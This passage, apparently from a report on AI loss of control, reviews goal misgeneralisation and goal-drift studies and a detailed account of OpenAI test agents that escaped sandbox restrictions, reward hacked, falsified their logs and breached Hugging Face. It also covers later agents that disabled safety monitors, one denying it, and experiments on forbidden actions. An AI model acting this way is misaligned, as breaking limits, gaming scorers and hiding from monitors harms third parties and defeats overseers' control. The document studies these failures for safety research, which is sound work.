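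The game, CoinRun, generates a new level each time. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully on its way to the end of the level.

Reaching the coin, going right and going to the wall had all earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn than reaching the coin. To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and kept going right in every one. But the estimates of its critic, the counterpart of Dreamer's, fit going to the wall better. They were highest just before the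 wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them.

In another experiment, an agent came to treat a means as an end. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible instrumental goal. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

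More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent, ACE, that never saw a coin away from the end during its initial training. ACE kept learning in the new levels, without any reward.

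Adding variety to training works best when designers know which coincidence to remove. In CoinRun, the designers knew because they had created the coincidence themselves. A hospital might not notice that one supplier was always the cheapest in its records, so it would have no reason to train the agent on cases where another supplier was cheaper.

### How firmly language models hold their goals

Language-model agents usually receive their goals in written instructions, and researchers have begun to measure how consistently the agents pursue them. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use a capability in pursuit of a goal. If the purchasing agent can compare ten suppliers when asked but checks only two when it places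 a real order, it is not fully goal-directed. The paper found that most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed on tasks that combined several abilities.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether an agent kept to its goal when the researchers changed the task. Changes that kept the task equally difficult had little effect, but irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract the agent. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity before and after the model reasoned. They used probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from that activity.

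Other experiments measure goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch.

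The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget invested in the right stocks. If a model invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. Over 20 runs per model, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with simple instructions to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with instructions to minimise emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal almost eliminated drift under pressure alone.

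The models did worse when they had to change course, pursuing profit temporarily and then returning to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a fully invested fund, their revised score equals the share of the money in the wrong stocks. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure when they had firm instructions to maximise profit.

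But many of them drifted when they took over from a weaker model. The researchers gave each one the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version where the goal changed, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

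A hospital could create the same situation by replacing its purchasing agent with a better model and giving it the old agent's records. The new agent might pass every test run without those records and still continue the old agent's stockpiling once it has them. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only 10 times, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

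Holding firmly to a goal can hinder oversight, because people may need to change the goal. Menon and colleagues tested this by editing a model's instructions after 15 steps, replacing the goal of maximising profit with minimising emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually adopted it. The models that failed may not have noticed the edit. Either way, a hospital that edited its agent's instructions could not assume that the agent would follow the new ones.

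### Whether "goal" explains anything

Sceptics argue that saying a model has a goal only redescribes its behaviour. If the only evidence that the CoinRun agent has the goal of going right is that it goes right, the goal doesn't explain the movement. Arike and colleagues avoid this problem by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having goals when that helps to predict its behaviour. They make no claims about what happens inside the models.

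The researchers' own results give sceptics some support. To find out what causes drift, they replaced a model's earlier replies with random strings of characters. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models tended to continue whatever pattern they saw. Producing random characters is hardly a goal, so perhaps the investing models were also just continuing the pattern of earlier trades rather than adopting a new goal. The evidence is only suggestive, since most correlations between this test and the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

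In the CoinRun results, one part of the agent moved it right while another assigned the most value to the wall, so "the agent's goal" may not refer to any single thing inside it. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" and acknowledge that other objectives might also explain the behavior they saw.

Still, a claim about an agent's goal does more than redescribe its behavior, because the claim can be wrong. If the agent's goal had been to go to the wall, it would have stopped there, and it didn't. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of responses. In a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 7%. The test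 requires assumptions about which goals are likely, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Evidence from inside a model could strengthen an explanation based on goals. As with the test for planning described earlier, researchers would have to change the model's information about its goal and see whether its behaviour changed too. (A similar disagreement about what words imply arises over calling an AI system "rogue", which the next section discusses.)

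An overseer can sometimes test the difference without settling the philosophical question. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent keeps choosing one glove supplier, and the hospital removes that firm from the approved list. If the agent switches to another approved firm, its preference may have been only a habit. If it starts buying the same firm's gloves through a reseller, the hospital should expect it to look for a way around the next restriction too.

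## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a hacking exercise, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. Most of what is known comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report describes the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

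The exercise, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a specified vulnerability. To pass, the agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

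### Warnings before the attack

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

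OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI paused several evaluations, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

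### From the first message to disclosure

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, some exploited a previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt service to get past the controls on internet access. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board to ask for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

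On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that had been exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents got into the company's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

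The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing provider, and stored material in an account belonging to a user of another company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

A large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet, the staff investigating found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

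### Cheating for a score

OpenAI found that agents had learned to reward hack, or earn high scores in unintended ways, during the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Such cheating and unauthorised probing became more common as training went on.

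ExploitGym gave the agents many reasons to cheat. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit with the specified vulnerability. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

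OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to calculate their flags without exploiting the target software. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed an automated grader would read the records of their actions and reject any flag obtained this way. They hoped to find something on Hugging Face that would help them fool the grader.

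Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

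The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI never checked how they obtained flags, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

### The goals that agents added

People assigned the task, and the instructions made clear that only the specified vulnerability would count. The agents then adopted goals that nobody had given them. They tried to learn how the scorer worked, replace impossible targets with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and get better access to the internet. These were instrumental goals, since each might have helped an agent pass.

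Agents also gave goals to one another. One agent took on a coordinating role and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. An overseer who read only OpenAI's instructions would have found none of these assignments.

The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain as a way to pass. Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task, for example by trying to shut down the program it was supposed to exploit. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but then decided "Sacrifice rational". It believed it had little to lose because it had already seen its calculated flag, which it thought had ruined its chances. But many agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks.

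OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they learned to cooperate through unofficial channels too. If so, the models acquired the goal of helping other agents by accident during training, as the CoinRun agent acquired its habit of going right.

### What the agents foresaw

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning. In some of them, the agents compared predicted outcomes, as a planner does. One agent had prepared a script to interfere with the scorer, but deleted it after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. Other agents set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after their own runs had ended.

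Many of the agents' forecasts were poor. Their computing environments sometimes reset without warning, and they hoped to use these resets to load easier targets or erase parts of their records. One agent noticed that earlier waves of resets had come at similar intervals, predicted when the next would come, and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the next wave came much later than it predicted.

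The attack doesn't look like the result of a careful long-term plan. Many agents joined without a clear idea of how joining would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even if everything else failed, the records there might contain something new.

The agents paid much more attention to the scorer than to people. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Agents also looked for ways around automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. The clearest attempts to deceive people targeted outsiders. For example, one agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

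The agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) suggested in an early account that they may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating someone to gain access). But the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

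The agents' written reasoning can't establish how much they foresaw, because they may have made predictions they didn't write down. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. Its finding that agents rarely planned against people is therefore less reliable than the extensive evidence that they planned against the scorer. Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances was outside the investigation. (Controlled experiments, discussed in the next section, can test this more directly.)

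### Whether the agents went "rogue"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the incident a significant loss of control. It fits the UN panel's definition, since for several days OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents. It does not fit the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the alert. Still, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get.

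John Thickstun, another computer scientist, sees the incident as an agent succeeding at its objective in an unintended way. This describes the cheating well, but "succeeding" overstates what the agents achieved, since they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

Two other commentators, Archer and Suhendra, reject the word "rogue". Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* warns against taking it to mean that models became conscious or decided on their own to attack someone. OpenAI prefers the term "misalignment", which covers behaviour that departs from what people intended or authorised.

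These views suggest different predictions about future incidents. If Russell is right that the main problem is control, more capable agents should escape from other environments too, including some where the tasks can be completed, and they should become harder to stop. Thickstun's explanation implies that incidents will be most common where the intended route is blocked or cheating earns a higher score, and that better tasks and scoring will reduce them. Those who reject the word "rogue" draw attention to the people who decide what agents may do. If those decisions matter most, incidents should become rarer when companies restrict agents' access and supervise them more closely.

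Activity was concentrated around unsolved tasks, which supports Thickstun's explanation, although that explanation doesn't account for agents that helped others to their own disadvantage. Some evidence also suggests that developers' choices matter. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. But OpenAI developed these tests after the attack, and agents may behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

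The meaning of "loss of control" may also matter in court. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July.

### Later disclosures

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on US government websites in unexpected ways. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* also describes an investigation by the AI research lab Transluce, which found that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The agents Transluce studied were often answering ordinary research questions, and some looked for vulnerabilities when the usual methods failed. This fits Thickstun's explanation,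 but it also shows that agents can behave this way outside a hacking exercise.

Two incidents in October are closer to Russell's concern because they affected the tools people use to supervise agents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol agent whose instructions forbade it to send messages on a workplace chat app. While repairing a testing system, it switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. The first agent may have taken its instructions too literally. The second agent's denial is more worrying, though it could have been a mistake. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

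In November, OpenAI disclosed a case very different from the July attack. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) describes a research model that, during training, was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system replaced the conversation so far with a summary to save space. The model then began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. In its reasoning, it called the recipient an "attacker".

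The agent never ran the scripts and sent no emails. The German headline *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026), or "OpenAI's AI agent tries to forward emails to third parties", overstates what happened. But the agent did continue with the scripts after seeing the real task again.

In July, the agents' extra goals had an understandable connection to passing a test. By contrast, copying emails could not have helped another agent with a document about fitness, so reward hacking is a poor explanation for its behaviour. It looks more like the behaviour of the investing models that took over another model's records and continued its mistakes. If losing track of the task caused the problem, fixing the scoring rules would not prevent it. An overseer would have to notice that the agent's work no longer matched its instructions before it ran the scripts.

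### What the pauses and reports changed

During the pause in early July, OpenAI fixed the known security flaw, rebuilt the service and erased the old messages, but this did not change the agents' behaviour. Its research model had trained while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. The day after testing resumed, agents running on that model created a new board by another method.

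OpenAI took much stronger measures after it discovered the attack. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July, it had shut down the known workloads using the family of research models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model, which had driven the attack, and of models derived from it. This also prevented the outside investigators from experimenting with the main model.

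OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If an alert is serious enough to page staff and they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff had let a run continue after tracing an alert to its agents.

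OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what the monitors needed to catch. The system also can't send alerts when monitoring is off. When OpenAI disclosed the October incidents, it said it had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

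The company now publishes reports on misaligned behaviour and notifies organisations its agents may have affected. The public can therefore learn of near misses, such as the email scripts, that outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. But companies still have considerable control over what outsiders learn. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which provided the records, set the dates those records covered and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. They say the removals did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

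METR wants independent researchers to investigate both questions after serious incidents. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and the researchers would need deep access. Transluce used data on the open web to find part of the activity on government websites and told OpenAI about it, so outsiders can sometimes discover incidents without a company's help. Tracing the behaviour to a particular stage of training would still require the company's records.

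## Experiments on loss of control and how far to trust them

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the events with one condition changed. Experimenters can, usually in a simulated company where mistakes harm nobody. Their results show fairly clearly when current agents break rules, but are much weaker evidence about whether people could permanently lose control of an agent.

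### When an agent loses sight of its rules

On long jobs, a summary often replaces an agent's earlier conversation. OpenAI's agent that wrote the email-copying scripts went off course after this happened. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the agent's goal but omits what the agent must not do.

The experiment varied three conditions independently. Goal pressure meant adding urgency, such as a release deadline, without giving the agent new permissions. Weakened constraints meant that the summary left out the prohibitions. An unsafe opportunity meant that the agent had a tool that could carry out a forbidden action, although it could always finish acceptably without using the tool, if necessary by reporting that it was stuck.

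In one task, an agent had to inspect a failed software release and prepare a plan for restoring the earlier version, but not carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent had to report the failure and wait for the person in charge. The summary without the rules mentioned only the goal of recovering the service, the failed check and a version that could be restored. With this summary, a model called hy4-preview restored that version without permission. When the summary included the rules, the same model asked the person in charge what to do.

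The main experiment had 1,200 runs in six domains, including email, calendars and software releases. Ying and colleagues tested five models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each percentage below is the share of 300 runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action.

| | No forbidden action possible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules visible** | 0% | 9.3% |
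| **Rules missing** | 0% | 55% |

Ying and colleagues report that the rate of forbidden actions rose from 0% to 55% when the rules were missing and the agent had an opportunity to act unsafely. The zeros are not very informative, because an agent cannot carry out an action that its tools don't allow. The increase from 9.3% to 55% is more informative. Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was possible, though MiniMax's rate fell slightly.

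However, all 28 violations with the rules visible came from one domain, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only one organisation's resources. (This follows from the totals for each domain. That domain had 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs combined missing rules with an available forbidden action, so at least 28 violations happened with the rules visible. The whole experiment had only 28 of those.) In that domain, agents broke a visible rule in 28 of 50 runs. As in the Hugging Face attack, they went outside their limits when the permitted route didn't work.

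A follow-up consisted of 250 runs across ten new domains, with all three conditions present in every run. Agents carried out forbidden actions in 62% of the runs. Across models, the rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7. Across tasks, it ranged from 20% for arranging access permissions to 100% for restoring software.

Ying and colleagues then repeated the 250 runs with the rules visible and saw no violations. This is strong evidence that the missing rules caused the violations in those ten domains. The follow-up did not include the file-recovery domain, so it does not show whether visible rules prevent violations when the permitted route fails.

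Summaries are dangerous when they omit the rules an agent must follow. In four of the ten domains, the researchers also tested summaries that kept the rules, and no agent broke them in 100 runs. With summaries that omitted the rules, the violation rate was 87%. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by storing an agent's permissions separately and showing them to the agent at every step, however much of the history the software compresses.

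An agent that breaks a rule it cannot see is not defying anyone. Suppose the hospital tells its purchasing agent to compare glove prices but not to order, and the summary says only "Secure the glove supply. Supplier A has stock." The agent might then place the order, as might a new clerk given the same note. Without the rules, some models were still more cautious than others. In a task about abusive accounts on a website, hy4-preview asked for approval before suspending anyone, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended five accounts immediately.

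Ying and colleagues use a weak definition of loss of control, which covers any unauthorised action that changes something outside the agent before a safeguard stops it. Deleting three emails without permission was enough to count. The experiment did not test the stronger sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, because the operators could have stopped any agent or removed its tools. The results also provide little evidence about self-directed goals, because the agents were mostly pursuing the task they had been given.

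### A score meant to predict loss of control

A more ambitious project tries to predict which models are closest to the conditions for a severe loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, start from theories of human crime and other harmful behaviour, which explain it by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. They give each model a score

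LoC = M × C × E

where M measures misaligned motives, C measures capabilities that could cause harm, and E measures the ability to evade monitoring. Each runs from 0 to 1. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12, and halving any one of them would halve the result.

The three factors cover 13 aspects of behaviour, measured with 29 tasks. The motives include self-preservation, power-seeking and flattery. The capabilities include hacking and the skills a model would need to copy itself to another computer. The tests of evasion include noticing and disabling a monitoring program. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

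Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by building 20 simulated scenarios, each in 20 versions. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could free some up by shutting down another agent. A run counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the dangerous action and a monitor running on GPT-4.1 missed it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Differences in the score therefore account for about 71% of the variation in average failure rates. With only 13 models, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. This makes the score better for ranking models than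 for predicting what a model will do in a particular situation.

These tests do not show that the score works in new settings. Huang and colleagues built every scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list, so a high correlation could partly reflect agreement between two tests of the same traits. The evidence would be more convincing if another team designed the scenarios without seeing the list, or if the score predicted which models cause incidents in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues themselves call for more realistic simulations.

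In some of the scenarios, the instructions also gave the agent a harmful goal. In one, they told it to save a malicious program in a hidden folder before deleting the original, so an agent that did this was following an assigned goal. Such behavior is useful evidence about what a model would do for a malicious operator, but poor evidence that it would develop such a goal itself.

The measures of motive have problems too. One test of "curiosity" gives a model a higher risk score the more often it asks what an ambiguous request means. If someone told the hospital's agent to order "the usual gloves" and the hospital used three kinds, the staff would want it to ask.

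Still, the results are evidence against treating capability as a measure of risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Models also tended to detect monitoring without acting against it, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness (knowledge of their own circumstances) but only 0.21 for sabotaging the monitor.

The score can also help developers decide what to fix. Huang and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on examples aimed at its three worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. They then told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at, which lowered the rate to 22%. Training on all five motives worked no better than training on the worst three and did more damage to the model's general abilities.

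### An audit of the earlier evidence

Uuk and colleagues examined the quality of older experiments. They chose 19 studies and assessed them against eight properties that theorists consider important for loss of control. Some studies were relevant to several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

Three of the researchers rated each assessment for three kinds of validity. Suppose an experimenter tells the hospital's purchasing agent that it will be shut down, and the agent locks the staff out. Construct validity is whether the test measures self-preservation or something else, such as a willingness to play a role suggested by the prompt. Content validity is whether the test covers enough forms of self-preservation, since an agent could also quietly make a backup of itself. External validity is whether the agent would also lock the staff out in a real hospital.

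For each kind of validity, the raters chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority choice became the rating. A single rating of "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Among the other studies, those with at least two ratings of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible" if they supported it or "highly implausible" if they counted against it. The rest made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

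The researchers then combined the studies of each property. They called a property highly plausible only if at least one study had that rating and none provided evidence against the property. They called it weakly plausible if the best evidence was weak but mostly favourable, and speculative if the evidence was evenly divided or every study was speculative. They also estimated how the verdicts would have changed if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

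| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
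| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues also describe loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for the risk but the evidence has serious flaws. The label is not a probability. If the only experiments on two dangers were equally artificial, both could be "weakly plausible" even if one had a 1% chance of happening and the other 60%. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control from the eight verdicts either, because there is no validated model of how the properties combine.

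A positive result on self-preservation can still be weak evidence. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in simulated crises, and some took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. But the scenarios made harm the only way for a model to protect its goal, so a model might have been solving the problem it was given rather than trying to survive. Some models also justified their actions by their value to the organisation. Neither of the two studies tested for slower and subtler behaviour, such as gathering resources in case of a shutdown, which would reveal more about a long-term planner.

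Two studies disagreed on whether models can replicate autonomously, which means making and maintaining copies of themselves without help. One found evidence that they can, while the other found that models fell short on tasks that replication would require. Neither showed a model copying itself and then continuing to run for long despite realistic obstacles.

Situational awareness is the most disputed property. Uuk and colleagues gave the most weight to a study in which models failed situational awareness tasks under controlled conditions. It was the only one of the 25 assessments with two ratings of "reasonable" for a clear verdict. Studies that did find awareness often could not rule out that the models had memorised public tests. The behavioural framework's average score of 0.71 suggests that models do have some awareness, but it comes from newer models and different tasks, such as finding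 a monitoring program among other files, which an agent can do well while knowing little about itself.

Experiments have also found that models sometimes deceive people in pursuit of a goal, though mostly in artificial settings.

The audit's scale does not separate the studies well. About 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so most studies were bound to get a "weakly" verdict. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The researchers also favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. That bias should have made loss of control look more plausible, yet no property received a verdict of "highly plausible".

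The audit covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it includes neither *The Missing Boundary* nor the behavioural framework, and its verdicts are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Both later projects would probably lose marks for external validity, because they too ran entirely in simulation.

Better evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly. None of the 25 assessments received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. To show convincingly that a model can escape and copy itself in the real world, researchers might have to let it do so. This is close to Cohen and colleagues' argument that a safe test cannot establish that a capable long-term planner is safe. Because strong evidence is hard to get, its absence should reassure people less than it would for a risk that researchers can test safely, but this difficulty does not make the danger more likely.

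### The judgement of the 2026 safety report

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 held that loss of control would require capabilities well beyond those of the systems at the time, and described recent progress towards them as modest. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also reported growing evidence that models can tell tests from real use and find ways to cheat on evaluations.

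The judgement was about the present, and the 2026 report was much less certain about the future. It found too little evidence to determine whether current capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. Even if experts agreed on a danger threshold for each capability, they might struggle to tell when a system had crossed it, because capabilities can interact in poorly understood ways. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also cautioned that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are.

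*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that capabilities were still insufficient for loss of control. It cited newer experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown, but treated them as evidence about separate parts of the risk.

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest reason to revise the February judgement. It affected real systems, so nobody can dismiss the agents' behaviour as a response to a made-up company. Yet OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents within days, which is consistent with the report's view that a full loss of control was still out of reach. *The Missing Boundary* shows that a missing line in a summary can be enough to cause lesser failures, without any advance in capability. Developers have also released more capable models since February, so the report's conclusion about the systems of that time does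 not establish what today's models could do.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of foresight. To do that, researchers would have to vary an agent's ability to simulate futures while keeping its goals and permissions the same, and count how often it evaded oversight. No published experiment appears to have done this, although several have come close.

*The Missing Boundary* changed the agent's information and tools but not its ability to look ahead. In the behavioural framework's tests, Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the average score for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%. But a model can use reasoning for many things besides predicting outcomes, and switching it on generally also raised the capability scores.

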